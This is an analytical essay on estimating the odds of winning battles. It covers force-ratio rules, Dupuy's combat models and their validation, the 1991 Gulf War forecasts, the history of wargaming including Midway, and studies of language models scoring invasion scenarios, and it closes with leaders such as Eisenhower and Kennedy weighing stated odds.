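The Dupuy Institute's *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule* tests the Army's version of the rule on division-level engagements fought between 1904 and 1991. The institute first used all the engagements with known force ratios, then removed 102 in which the attacker made only a limited effort, such as a battalion probing a much larger position.

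| Attackers per defender | Attacker won, wider set | Attacker won, narrower set | Engagements, narrower set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.99 | 42% | 52% | 62 |
| 1.00–1.49 | 55% | 62% | 133 |
| 1.50–1.99 | 59% | 66% | 108 |
| 2.00–2.49 | 71% | 80% | 49 |
| 2.50–2.99 | 83% | 83% | 48 |
| 3.00–3.49 | 69% | 70% | 40 |
| 3.50–3.98 | 77% | 76% | 29 |
| 4.06–5.87 | 65% | 73% | 55 |
| 6.06–7.90 | 88% | 88% | 17 |

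In the narrower set, attackers won two of the ten engagements below 0.5 to 1 and all 19 above 8 to 1.

Attackers in these records won more than half the time at ratios of 1.0–1.49 to one. Between 2.5 and 3.49 to one, they won about 77% of the 88 engagements in the narrower set, whereas the Army's rule implies roughly a 50% chance at three to one. The rule is therefore badly calibrated and underestimates attackers' chances. A commander who believed it and attacked only with at least a 60% chance of success would turn down attacks of a kind that usually succeeded.

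The odd-looking drop from 83% to 69% just above three to one may be due to chance, which would produce a gap that large between groups of about fifty battles roughly one time in ten.

### How much the force ratio predicts

The table can also show how well a forecaster would do knowing only the force ratio. This calculation uses the narrower set of 570 engagements, because the institute describes the wider set as 672 engagements but its printed rows add up to 653. Attackers won about 69% of the 570. A forecaster who always gave the attacker a 69% chance of winning would have a Brier score of about 0.215. Using the success rate for each band of force ratio instead would lower the score only to about 0.199.

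The force ratio has a resolution of about 0.016 in the Brier decomposition. That figure is too high, because the forecaster's success rates come from the same battles used to score the forecasts. Sorting 570 battles into 13 bands at random would produce an apparent gain of about 0.0045, more than a quarter of the improvement. The force ratio still carries some information, since attackers won about half the time when slightly outnumbered and nearly always at very high force ratios. But most engagements fall between 1:1 and 3:1, where the force ratio tells a staff little more than the base rate does.

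### Dupuy's scoring models

Trevor Dupuy tried to add what the ratio leaves out. In simplified form, his Quantified Judgment Model (QJM) works in four steps:

1. Score each weapon for lethality and add up the scores for each side.
2. Multiply each total by factors for circumstances such as terrain, weather, defensive posture and surprise.
3. Multiply again by a combat effectiveness value, which stands for leadership, training, morale and similar qualities.
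4. Divide the attacker's result by the defender's. A ratio above 1 predicts that the attacker will win.

Suppose the attacker's weapons score 120 and the defender's 60, and a prepared position on good ground multiplies the defender's score by 1.8. The ratio is 120/108, or 1.11, and the model predicts an attacker's victory. If the analyst also rates the defending troops 20% more effective, the ratio falls to 0.93 and the prediction reverses. These numbers are illustrative, but models that multiply many judgments together are typically this sensitive.

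The effectiveness value is the hardest factor to set. Analysts often estimate it from earlier battles by comparing how well a nation's troops did with how well they would be expected to do given their weapons and circumstances. This is reasonable if those battles are not the ones used to test the model, but if the analyst adjusts the value after seeing the test battles' results, the model will appear more accurate than it is.

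In 1990 Dupuy and the mathematician James Taylor produced a successor to the QJM, the Tactical Numerical Deterministic Model (TNDM). It replaced the QJM's series of snapshots of a battle with differential equations, in the tradition of Lanchester, that represented time as continuous.

*Validating Trevor Dupuy's Combat Models* (Lawrence, 2010) collects the test results. Dupuy built the QJM on 60 engagements from the Second World War and tested it on 21 others in 1973. It was 95% accurate on those 21 and 93% accurate on all 81. In 1979 a revised version correctly predicted success or failure in about 85% of 66 engagements.

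These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Lawrence writes that it is unclear what the first two percentages measure, but he suspects they are the share of winners predicted correctly. Dupuy's organisation published no validation report, and the figures seem to include corrections it made to the model because of the tests. The 81 engagements include the 60 used to build the model, and 35 of the 66 engagements come from those 81. If the revised model still predicted 93% of those 35 correctly, it predicted only about 76% of the 31 new ones correctly. Always predicting that the attacker would win would have been right for 69% of the 570 engagements in the institute's later set.

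In 1996 the institute ran a better-designed test. It applied the TNDM, without adjusting it beforehand, to 76 battalion-level engagements that historians had assembled for other purposes, and published the results. In a summary, Lawrence calls the model's predictions accurate but gives no success rate for this test. Later tests on the Battle of Kursk were less strict, because the institute used the results of one to raise the effectiveness value from 2.5 to 3.0 for the next.

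The TNDM is a commercial product of the Dupuy Institute, so the 1996 test was not truly independent, as Lawrence acknowledges. He reports that most of the US Defense Department's combat models had undergone no validation, so Dupuy's models have at least been checked more than competing models.

### Why a predicted winner is not a probability

A deterministic model produces the same output every time it receives the same inputs. The Tactical Numerical Deterministic Model (TNDM) might predict an attacker's victory both in a close battle, with a power ratio of 1.05, and in a one-sided battle, with a ratio of 3.0, but neither ratio is a probability.

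If 85% of a model's predictions come true, treating each predicted win as an 85% chance is more accurate than treating it as certain. It lowers the Brier score from 0.15 to 0.1275, where lower is better. But the average can hide a large difference between easy and hard cases. A model that picked the winner in 39 of 40 lopsided battles and 17 of 26 close ones would also be right in 85% of the 66. A commander facing a close battle, who has the most reason to consult the model, would then believe a prediction had an 85% chance of being right when the chance was 65%.

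One remedy is to group past predictions by power ratio and count how often the predictions in each group came true, as the force-ratio table does for troop numbers. Another is to account for uncertainty in the inputs. In the Lanchester example, the attackers win if each defender is less than about 2.8 times as effective as an attacker. If the staff estimates that factor at 2.5, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.5, the attackers' chance of winning is about 71%. Simulations that run a battle thousands of times account for uncertainty in many inputs at once. The 71% estimate still depends on the staff's guess about its own error and on Lanchester's equations being right.

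### Leadership and material strength

*Predicting Battle Outcomes with Classification Trees* (Coban, 2001), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, tested how well the known facts about a battle predict its result. It applied classification trees, an early form of machine learning, to battles from 1600 to 1982. A classification tree sorts battles with a series of questions, such as whether the attacker had better leadership or more tanks, and predicts a winner at the end of each branch. The trees correctly predicted the winner in up to 79% of battles not used in training. Objective variables such as force ratio could not explain the outcomes alone, and judgments of relative leadership had a large effect.

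That result supports Dupuy's decision to include human qualities, but it probably overstates what a commander could predict. Historians rate leadership and morale after the battle, when they know who won, and are likely to rate the winning general more highly as a result. A staff has to rate the enemy's leadership beforehand. Coban's test was independent of Dupuy's model, but it used the US Army's battle database, which Dupuy's organisation had compiled. Later researchers found significant errors in that database.

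In *Military Power* (2006), the political scientist Stephen Biddle concludes that the standard measures of military capability predict real military outcomes no better than coin flips. He argues that force employment, the tactics and doctrine with which an army uses its equipment, matters more. In his account, armies since 1918 have survived modern firepower by using cover, dispersing, suppressing the enemy with fire and combining different arms, and some armies cannot do this well. An analyst who counts only equipment will therefore overrate a well-equipped but unskilled army, such as Iraq's in 1991, and underrate a poorly equipped but skilled one, such as North Vietnam's.

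Biddle's coin-flip result doesn't contradict the force-ratio table. He criticises measures common in political science, which often describe a whole country's resources, while the table counts the troops at a particular battle. National resources may also predict victory poorly, even if they matter a great deal, because a plainly weaker state will usually avoid war unless it has some other advantage. The wars that do occur therefore tend to be between sides of roughly equal overall strength.

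### Forecasts of the 1991 Gulf War

An analyst who tests a combat model on a past battle already knows the outcome. The 1991 Gulf War is a rare case in which several forecasters published numerical forecasts beforehand. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) compares many of them.

| Forecaster | Basis | US casualties | Ground war |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Third Army | Staff planning | 20,000 in five days | 3–4 weeks |
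| Barry Posen | Casualty rates in earlier wars | 4,000–10,000 | About 20 days |
| Joshua Epstein | Combat model | 3,000–16,000 | 15–21 days |
| Trevor Dupuy | TNDM | 3,337 or 5,759 | 10–14 days |
| John Mearsheimer | Qualitative comparison | Fewer than 1,000 killed | A week or less |
| Actual result | | 519, including 102 killed | 100 hours |

The Third Army was the headquarters that planned the US Army's part in the campaign. Anderson writes in his introduction that the Third Army also forecast a six-month war, but he later traces that figure to a 2005 report in *The Economist*, which attributed it to the Pentagon. The figure of three to four weeks came from the Third Army's operations officer.

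Sources also give different figures for Dupuy's forecast. The Dupuy Institute's *Forecasting the 1990-1991 Gulf War* (2016) lists his estimates for five scenarios, from 380 casualties for an air campaign alone to as many as 16,645 for a frontal assault. Anderson uses 3,337 casualties and a war of 42 days in total, and reports that Dupuy had earlier told Congress to expect no more than 2,000 casualties. Dupuy's *Accuracy of Pre-Kuwait War Forecasts* (1991), written three weeks after the fighting ended, gives 5,759 for his preferred scenario. Compared with the 519 casualties that Anderson cites, the Third Army's figure was more than 38 times too high. Dupuy's was about six times too high if his forecast is taken as 3,337, and about eleven times if it is taken as 5,759. His estimate of the war's total length was almost exact.

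Dupuy had expected his casualty estimates to be accurate to within 50%. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016) concedes that they were not. It gives the official count as 614, but Dupuy's lowest range for any scenario with a ground attack began at 1,451. He had underestimated the effect of the bombing, how surprised the Iraqis would be and how superior the coalition's troops were. He had also assumed that 480,000 Iraqi soldiers faced 435,000 from the coalition. By the time of the ground attack, desertion and bombing had reduced the Iraqis to between 200,000 and 220,000, while the coalition had about 540,000.

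After the war, Dupuy changed the model's assumptions about bombing, surprise and effectiveness, and it produced an estimate of 496 casualties for the ground war. Anderson reports that scaling Dupuy's estimate down to a five-day war gives 540. Both figures are close to the actual number, so the equations may be sound. But a commander has only the inputs available beforehand, and with those the model's estimate was several times too high.

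The institute's own comparison does not support Lawrence's claim that Dupuy's forecast was the lowest and most accurate public estimate made before the war. In that comparison, the institute credits Mearsheimer, a political scientist who used no combat model, with fairly judging how much better the coalition's troops were.

The Third Army's error may have come from lookup tables. Anderson reproduces one from an Army planning manual, based mainly on the First World War and the Korean War, which puts a division's battle losses against a fortified zone at 6.3% on the first day and 3.2% on each later day. At those rates, a division of 15,000 would lose about 2,900 soldiers in five days, and seven divisions would lose about 20,000. Anderson doesn't show that planners made this calculation. The table doesn't account for the enemy's quality, so it predicts the same losses against a demoralised army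 as against a determined one.

Because of the high forecasts, the Army Reserve called up all or part of 24 hospitals to provide 10,000 beds, and the Army signed contracts for supplies and equipment, of which it cancelled $111 million after the war. The early forecasts may have proved wrong partly because they influenced the plan of attack. They probably assumed a frontal attack by a single Army corps, and concern about casualties was one reason the US government approved a flanking attack by two. The change of plan does not explain the Third Army's estimate, which was still 20,000 in mid-February 1991, days before the ground attack.

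*Users' Guide to the Oak Ridge Spreadsheet Battle Model* (Hartley, 1991) describes a model built at a US government research site. Its equations were fitted to more than 600 past battles, and it gives a range with every prediction. The guide's worked example, on a screen dated 16 January 1991, predicts a ground battle of 6.6 days with about 1,300 casualties for the attacker. The ranges, meant to contain 90% of cases, run from 2.7 to 16 days and from 320 to 9,300 casualties. Both contain the actual outcome, although the guide appeared in May, after the Gulf War. Such a wide casualty range is not much help in deciding how many hospitals to send, but it shows the uncertainty that a single figure would leave out. The model also plots each new battle against its historical data and warns the user when the battle lies too far outside them.

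None of this tests a win probability. Every forecaster in the table who predicted a result expected the coalition to win, so the coalition's victory doesn't show which of them forecast better.

### The "base of sand"

The poor forecasts intensified a dispute among the analysts who built combat models. In 1991 two of them, Paul Davis and Donald Blumenthal of RAND, called the trouble "the base of sand problem". According to the Dupuy Institute, the criticism was that the models' underlying methods and assumptions were of doubtful accuracy and validity.

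The problem is serious because combat models are built on other models. A campaign model may take its rates of advance and loss from a model of smaller battles, which takes them from a table compiled decades earlier. An error in the table affects every result that depends on it, and adding detail to the campaign model can make the output look more reliable without correcting the error. For example, RAND's own three-to-one rule was part of a campaign model but fitted only 19 of 98 real engagements. An AI adviser trained on millions of battles simulated in such a model would learn the same faulty rule and be confident in estimates based on it.

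The Dupuy Institute wrote in 2016 that many of the questions from 1991 remained unaddressed. The institute sells a competing model, so it has an interest in that view, but the owners of other models could answer its complaint about missing validation by publishing tests.

### What battle records leave out

Checking a model against past battles is better than not checking it, but a database of battles contains only the attacks that commanders chose to make. An outnumbered commander who attacks usually has a reason, such as surprise or better troops. Suppose outnumbered attackers win 52% of the time with surprise and would win 20% without it, but only those with surprise attack. The win rate in the database will be 52%, and a commander without surprise who relies on it will overestimate the chance of success by 32 percentage points. This selection also makes numerical superiority look less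 valuable than it is, because the outnumbered attackers in the database usually had some other advantage.

The records also depend on what their compilers count as an attack. When the Dupuy Institute removed limited attacks, the success rate of slightly outnumbered attackers rose from 42% to 52%. The higher figure is probably the better base rate for a staff planning a full assault, but a staff planning a probe would want the limited attacks that the institute removed.

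The success rates are also less certain than they would be if the 570 engagements were independent tests. In an earlier version of the database, 87% of the cases with known force ratios came from the Second World War, many of them from the same few campaigns.

The largest doubt is whether old battles resemble new ones. Coban found that leadership was an important predictor for centuries, but that air sorties, tanks and intelligence mattered more in the twentieth century. The institute's division-level data end in 1991, before small drones became common in combat. Base rates also change. Lindley and Schildkraut found that the states that started wars won more than 70% of them before 1900 but only about a third since 1945. These rates are for whole wars, which depend on politics as well as fighting, but they show how much a historical rate can change. A forecaster who kept predicting a 70%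 chance of victory for these states after 1945 would have a Brier score of about 0.36, much worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%.

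## Wargames and repeated simulation

A wargame lets a staff try out an attack that nobody has made. People play the opposing commanders, and rules, dice or umpires decide what happens when their forces meet. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, says a wargame must have human players, so a computer program running by itself does not count. The distinction matters for win probabilities because a program can simulate the same battle ten thousand times overnight, while most wargames are played only once.

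### Odds on dice

In 1824 Georg von Reisswitz, a Prussian artillery lieutenant, presented a game called Kriegsspiel ("wargame") to the army, which soon made it compulsory in officer training. Two teams wrote orders for troops on a detailed map. Umpires moved the pieces in steps of two minutes and showed each team only what its commanders could have seen. Heinemann (2024), in *Kriegsspiel dice*, describes how the game settled close combat:

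1. The umpire worked out the ratio between the two sides' numbers.
2. The ratio pointed to one of five special dice, for odds of 1:1, 3:2, 2:1, 3:1 and 4:1.
3. Terrain, the types of unit and the situation could change the choice. A unit with a 3:1 advantage in a bad position might drop three dice and fight at even odds.
4. The umpire rolled the die, which gave the casualties and showed whether the beaten unit fell back, retreated in disorder or fled.

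In Reisswitz's wargame, each side had a 50% chance of winning when their numbers were equal. The US Army's rule gives an attacker even odds at three to one, but the two rules do not directly conflict because Reisswitz adjusted for terrain and position separately.

Reisswitz used dice for two reasons. First, troops perform very differently from one day to the next because of their emotions and mistakes in judging distance. Second, if the same attack always produced the same result, players would calculate the best move and never need a reserve. He wrote that a sensible commander prepares for both a good and a bad outcome.

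Reisswitz's reasons for using dice were sounder than the casualty rates he assigned to them. He took the rates for gunfire from tests on a shooting range, and they were so high that a group of officers began reworking them in 1826. A Berlin wargaming society made infantry fire deadlier again in 1846. Men on a range aim calmly at targets that do not shoot back, so Reisswitz's high rates were probably an early case of distribution shift.

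The rules also became tedious. In 1876 Julius von Verdy du Vernois proposed letting the umpire decide results from experience, without dice or tables, a form that became known as free Kriegsspiel. A year later Julius Naumann objected that players would suspect the umpire of bias, and many umpires had little or no combat experience.

Some modern games still settle fights by fixed rules, using a combat results table that gives an outcome for every combination of force ratio and die roll. In others, umpires still decide the results, sometimes with a computer's help. Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, warns that these umpires may choose results that lead to a situation the game's sponsors need. A game run that way can expose defects in a plan, but he holds that it cannot show who would win.

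Another weakness of fixed rules is that a rare run of dice rolls can shape the result. Rubel describes a board game in which a small Red fleet scored a hit only on a 1 or 2 on a ten-sided die. Red rolled five hits in a row, which should happen about three times in ten thousand, and badly damaged a larger Blue fleet. A Blue player complained that this was "a dice game, not a capabilities game". Rubel thinks the real factors that the dice represent would combine to produce such a result even less often.

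A game or simulation that rolls separately for every shot can make disasters look much too rare, because real hits often share a cause. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Blue's radar fails, and that each incoming missile has an 80% chance of hitting if it does and about a 17% chance if it doesn't. The average is about 20% per missile, but five hits in a row happen about 1.7% of the time, some fifty times as often as when each missile gets a separate roll at 20%.

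### The game before Midway

In early May 1942, the Japanese navy held a wargame aboard the battleship *Yamato* of its plan to capture Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific. Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome, chief of staff to Yamamoto Isoroku, the admiral behind the plan, ran the game. The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) recounts the best-known episode. The player commanding the US side sent bombers from Midway against the Japanese carriers, and an umpire rolled nine hits, enough to sink the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Ugaki cut the nine hits to three, which kept the *Akagi* afloat. The *Kaga* still sank, but it reappeared in a later game about New Caledonia and Fiji. In the actual battle a month later, US aircraft destroyed both ships and two other carriers.

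No records of the game survive. The story comes from a 1951 book co-written by Fuchida Mitsuo, who commanded the *Akagi*'s air group and attended the game. Historians have since shown that he got other things wrong, including his claim that Japanese aircraft were minutes from launching when the American dive bombers arrived. Official records put those aircraft in their hangars. The museum treats Fuchida as the only witness, but Hanson (2016), in *Improving Operational Wargaming*, a study written at the US Army's staff college, notes that his co-author Okumiya was one of the game's umpires. The book may therefore rest on two participants' memories, although Hanson does not consider Okumiya impartial.

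Even if the story is true, Ugaki may have been right to overturn the result. In the real battle, B-17 bombers from Midway found the Japanese carriers, dropped dozens of bombs from high altitude and hit nothing. Nine hits by such bombers was implausible, and the museum's curator considers his decision sound.

A second incident, which Hanson takes from the historians Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully, is harder to defend. The player commanding the US side tried a surprise attack on the flank of the Japanese carriers. The umpires declared the move impossible, repositioned the US carriers and replayed the turn. In the actual battle, the US fleet attacked at essentially that time and place. Popular versions combine the two incidents. *H-006-1*, from the Naval History and Heritage Command, the US Navy's history office, says that the umpire ruled the American player's actions impossible and that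 the Japanese losses were "resurrected", as if the officers had rejected a single accurate forecast.

There is more agreement that the game was not a serious test of the plan. Parshall and Tully call it "four days of scripted silliness", and Hanson finds no dispute in the historical record that it left the plan virtually unchanged. CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow* describes how the Japanese navy had long used games as evidence for plans its leaders already favoured. But the navy did not always ignore bad results. In February 1942 it gamed an attack on the British in India, and the idea faded after the game went badly.

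The Midway game also exposed a gap in the plan, which was its useful result. At the end, Yamamoto asked what the carriers would do if a US fleet appeared while their aircraft were away attacking the island. The carrier force's air officer replied that they would wipe it out. Yamamoto then ordered the force to hold back half its level bombers, armed with torpedoes. The force did not follow this order, and some historians regard that failure as the greatest single cause of the defeat. The nine hits came from one roll of the dice and would have been weak evidence about the chance of success even if Ugaki had let them stand.

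An umpire who corrects only unwelcome results makes a plan look better than it is, even when each correction is reasonable. Suppose a plan has a 50% chance of success under the game's rules and the umpire replays every defeat once. The plan will then succeed 75% of the time. If Ugaki thought the table made high-altitude bombers too accurate, the fair correction was to change the table before anyone rolled. The same bias arises in software simulations when an analyst looks for errors only in the runs that the friendly side lost.

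The US military had a similar dispute sixty years later. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million wargame, retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded a much weaker Red force and sank most of the US fleet on the first day. The umpires refloated the fleet so the game could meet its other training objectives, then restricted Red so tightly that Van Riper stepped down. Hanson reports that many wargame theorists accept such interventions if the umpires document what they changed and why, to preserve the lessons of the first result.

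### Players who expect to win

Players can also bring their own optimism to a game. Dominic Johnson, whose evolutionary models of overconfidence appear in the section on theory, tested this with colleagues in an experiment published in 2006. About 200 people used networked computers to play the leaders of countries in a dispute over newly discovered diamonds. Before starting, they predicted how they would rank among all the players.

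This design makes it possible to check whether the group is overconfident. If 200 players are ranked from 1 to 200, their average rank must be 100.5, so a group whose average prediction is much better than that is overconfident, whichever players turn out to be right. According to the summary in *Dead Certain* (Johnson, McDermott and colleagues, 2012), the men were overconfident about their chances but the women were not, and the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. The 2006 experiment found this link for unprovoked attacks in particular, and also found that the players who expected to do best tended to do worst.

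An observer who knew only the players' predictions would therefore have done better to bet on the less confident players. Why the more confident players did badly is less clear. Their confidence may have led them into damaging wars, or weaker players may have been poorer judges of their own ability. Either way, overconfidence did not bring the advantage in this game that it does in Johnson's evolutionary models.

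*Dead Certain* reports a follow-up with 130 men, mostly students, at the University of California at Santa Barbara. Each read about three crises (a hijacked airliner, a resurgent Taliban and a possible coup in Latin America) and chose among forms of concession, negotiation and attack. They then rated, on a scale from 0 to 10, how likely their choice was to succeed. Those who gave higher ratings had chosen more aggressive options overall.

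The crises had no outcome, so nobody could say which ratings were too high. The participants also rated a policy they had already picked, and someone who likes using force may both choose it and rate it highly. Neither experiment gave players a probability from an outside source, so the results do not show whether an inflated figure from an AI adviser would encourage attacks in the same way as a player's own confidence.

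### Why one game gives no probability

Practitioners commonly say that wargames produce insights, not proofs. Rubel says a game can at best indicate what might happen in a situation and what might cause it. Players see how places, timing and forces relate, which prepares them for decisions. One joint US game, for example, showed that none of the services had invested enough in suppressing enemy air defences to support an early airborne assault. This finding was valuable, and acting on it did not require a win probability.

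The simplest obstacle to estimating a probability from wargames is that too few games are played. One game is as weak a guide to the odds as one battle. Even five wins in five games would not rule out a 55% chance of winning at the usual 5% significance level, because a side with that chance would win five in a row just over 5% of the time.

Five games are also hard to treat as five trials of the same experiment. Officers who play a second time will have learned from the first game, and different officers will make different decisions. Rubel adds that players take more risks than in war. No lives are at stake, and the game ends on a known day, so players don't have to save forces for the day after. In Cold War games, Blue players often lost their amphibious ships because they had left them exposed.

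The umpires' assumptions also affect the result. In the US Navy's Global War Game of 2000, players had to act very quickly early in a conflict to avoid catastrophic losses. A small group of experts played the national leadership and, under pressure from the game's directors, approved decisions quickly and aggressively. Blue struck first and won decisively. The conclusion afterwards was that fast, networked command was highly beneficial. Rubel rejects that conclusion because real national leaders would not have behaved like this group.

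One large military organisation tried to overcome the problem by pooling many games and giving more weight to findings that recurred. But it counted senior experts' comments rather than what happened in the games. The same experts tended to attend game after game, so an opinion that one person repeated at six games could look like six independent findings.

### Frequency in the model and in the world

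Repetition solves part of this. Rubel accepts that a hundred or a thousand plays would put a freak run of dice in perspective, and military analysts already run campaign simulations many times for this reason. To show what repetition leaves unsolved, it helps to separate several sources of uncertainty that Rubel takes from the wargaming scholar John Hanley:

- Chance in the starting conditions, such as where a submarine is. Analysts can draw a new position for each run if they know how likely each one is.
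- Chance in the results of actions, such as whether a missile hits. More runs average this out.
- The free choices of an opponent. More runs help only if the program's enemy chooses as the real one would.
- Parts of the problem that people understand too poorly to model, such as an enemy commander's beliefs. More runs do not help.

The share of simulated runs that end in victory matches the real chance of victory only if the model's inputs and rules are right.

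Suppose six rafts carry a company across a river, and the crossing succeeds if at least four reach the far bank. Based on exercises, the staff enters into a simulation an 80% chance that each raft will get across. The crossing then succeeds in about 90% of runs. But the river is in flood, and each raft actually has a 60% chance, which makes the chance of a successful crossing 54%.

| Runs | Expected result | Margin of error from chance (95%) | True chance |
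|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | ±5.9 points | 54% |
| 10,000 | 90% | ±0.6 points | 54% |
| 1,000,000 | 90% | ±0.06 points | 54% |

The wrong input affects every run, so adding runs makes the estimate more precise without correcting the error. A display reading "90.1%, plus or minus 0.06" would accurately describe the program's results but be off by 36 percentage points for the actual river.

The staff can do better by varying the input. If it considers 60%, 70% and 80% equally likely values for each raft's chance of crossing, the whole crossing succeeds in 54%, 74% and 90% of runs, and the average is 73%. The commander should see all three results and not just the average, because a patrol could check the state of the river. The average is still only as reliable as the three values the staff chose. Only a comparison with real outcomes, like the tests of combat models described earlier, can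 reveal an error the staff has not imagined.

### Language models as players

Large language models can replace the human players in a wargame, who were the hardest part to repeat. A program can put the same crisis to a model thousands of times without the model learning or getting tired. The answers still vary because the software picks words partly at random. That variation measures how consistent the model is, not how uncertain the war is. Counting a hundred runs as a hundred independent judgments would be a mistake, because they all come from the same training. The organisation that counted its experts' repeated comments made much the same mistake.

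Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, used repetition to find out what drives a model's answers. He wrote five scenarios, including a pre-emptive war, a humanitarian intervention and an invasion of a breakaway island. Each came with seven facts that he could set to one of two values:

- the probability of a quick victory (at least 70%, or at most 30%);
- domestic support;
- international condemnation;
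- the attacker's military deaths;
- civilian deaths;
- economic damage;
- whether the opportunity to attack was about to close.

Seven facts with two values each make 128 combinations, so the five scenarios produced 640 short descriptions, or vignettes. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to score each one 100 times, for 64,000 runs in all, on a scale from 0 (definitely do not invade) to 100 (definitely invade).

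The average score was 34.9. A high stated probability of victory raised it by 22.9 points, and high domestic support raised it by 25.6. Each of the four costs lowered it by between 5.7 and 8.9 points. A high stated probability of victory added 30.9 points when the public supported the war, but only 14.8 when it did not.

Harms lowered the score more when victory was likely. High military deaths took 10.4 points off the score at high odds and 4.8 at low odds. This is roughly what the action threshold predicts, since an attack that will probably fail is a bad idea whether the harms are large or small. It does not show that GPT-4o-mini weighted the harms correctly, because the experiment has no right answer to compare with the scores.

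High odds also made the answers less consistent, raising the standard deviation across the 100 runs of a vignette by 2.1 points on average, though hardly at all in the scenario about defending a partner. Part of this may come from the scale, because low odds push scores towards the bottom, where they have less room to vary. Even so, GPT-4o-mini's answer about a promising attack is less repeatable than its answer about a poor one. A staff could see the spread by asking many times, but this would not rule out advice that is consistently bad.

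Chupilkin repeated one scenario, a war over spheres of influence, on four other models.

| Model | Average score | Effect of high odds of victory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7 | +24.9 |
| GPT-4o | 2.1 | +1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 3.0 | 26.5 | +3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 39.1 | −7.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.6 | +9.4 |

He calls the results remarkably consistent across models, except for Sonnet on victory. But the same stated odds moved one model's score by 25 points and another's by less than 2, and made Sonnet less willing to invade. These differences matter more to a commander, because a headquarters that changed its software could receive different advice about the same plan. All five models are now old, and their successors may respond differently.

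The wording of the question also makes it unclear what the scores measure. Every vignette ends by asking whether to invade Country B, even the one in which Country B is a partner that has asked for help against an invasion by Country C. That scenario had the highest average score, 43.4, so GPT-4o-mini presumably took the question to be whether to approve the plan, not whether to invade the partner. It is safer to read the scores as general willingness to use force than as answers to the question as Chupilkin worded it.

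*The Prompt War* had no human players, so it cannot show whether people would have reacted to the odds differently. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) by Max Lamparth and colleagues, which Chupilkin cites, directly compared people with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The people were 214 national security experts playing in teams, and the models, including GPT-4, simulated such teams. The experts and the models broadly agreed, but they differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the models did. A staff that used these models to stand in for an enemy commander could therefore run the game thousands of times and still learn little about how that commander's character might change the result.

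## Cases in which leaders were given odds

Leaders have also received estimates before real operations, and official papers, notes and memoirs show how some of them responded. Three cases are unusually well documented: Dwight Eisenhower's decision to drop airborne troops into Normandy in 1944, John F. Kennedy's to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, and Barack Obama's to raid a compound in Pakistan in 2011.

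### The airborne landings on D-Day

The Allied plan for 6 June 1944 was to land two American airborne divisions behind Utah Beach during the night before the seaborne troops came ashore. Air Chief Marshal Sir Trafford Leigh-Mallory, who commanded the Allied Expeditionary Air Force, expected a disaster and on 30 May urged Eisenhower, the supreme commander, to cancel the drop. The Pritzker Military Museum & Library's *Secret Cable from General Eisenhower to General Marshall Reporting on Airborne Success* gives a forecast of 70% casualties for the gliders and nearly 50% for the airborne troops. It doesn't name the forecaster, but Eisenhower's memoirs attribute similar figures to Leigh-Mallory.

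Eisenhower replied that he agreed about the risks but that the whole invasion needed the drop, and he told Leigh-Mallory to work out every measure that might reduce the danger. In his memoirs he recalled that cancelling would also have meant giving up Utah Beach, and that experience in Sicily and Italy did not support such a pessimistic forecast. According to a participant's account in Air & Space Forces Magazine, senior officers disagreed sharply about the airborne plan, and Eisenhower had decided that the expected gains were well worth losses of up to 33%. Leigh-Mallory had forecast much higher losses, so Eisenhower probably believed a lower figure rather than accepting the forecast and going ahead anyway.

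The losses were lighter than the forecast. A count made that August put the two divisions' D-Day casualties at about 2,500, half of them missing. Some 13,000 men had arrived by parachute and others by glider, so the casualties were less than 20% of the force. The museum describes the glider losses as heavy but below the prediction. It is not clear how to score that part of the forecast, because losing 70% of the gliders would not necessarily mean losing 70% of the men in them. A glider that breaks up in a hedgerow may still deliver its soldiers alive.

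Leigh-Mallory had estimated the casualties from the drop, but Eisenhower also had to consider what might happen without it. If 15,000 men took part and a defeat at Utah Beach would be as bad as 20,000 casualties, a 50% casualty rate would mean 7,500 casualties, and the drop would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of defeat by more than 37.5 percentage points. A 20% rate would mean 3,000 casualties, and the drop would have to lower that chance by more than 15 points. These numbers are invented, but they show how Eisenhower could take a high casualty forecast seriously and still go ahead.

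Leigh-Mallory's warning also cast doubt on whether the mission would succeed, because divisions that had lost half their men might not have been able to hold the exits from the beach. Eisenhower therefore could not answer it by saying that the mission was essential. The record of earlier drops gave him a better reason to discount the forecast, but it was a weak base rate because it covered only a handful of operations in different terrain.

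### The Joint Chiefs' "fair chance"

In early 1961 the CIA was training Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro, and President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, to review the plan. They replied on 3 February in the *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, which the State Department later published. Under the plan, about 1,000 exiles would land near the town of Trinidad. Cuba had 32,000 soldiers and police and at least 200,000 militia. The Chiefs concluded that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success".

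Friedman describes how different people understood this phrase. Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote it, told the historian Peter Wyden fifteen years later that the Chiefs had put the odds at about three in ten, and that he regretted not insisting on figures. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara recalled understanding that the plan was unlikely to work. General David Shoup, the Marine Corps commandant, said he took the phrase to mean that the plan should have accomplished its mission. Kennedy came to believe that the Chiefs had endorsed the plan.

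The 30% figure is uncertain. Gray gave it long after the invasion had failed, when hindsight could have lowered it, and the 1961 memorandum contains no number. Shoup sat with the Joint Chiefs, so his optimistic reading is evidence that not all of them had 30% in mind. The phrase may have hidden a disagreement among the Chiefs and also confused the people they advised.

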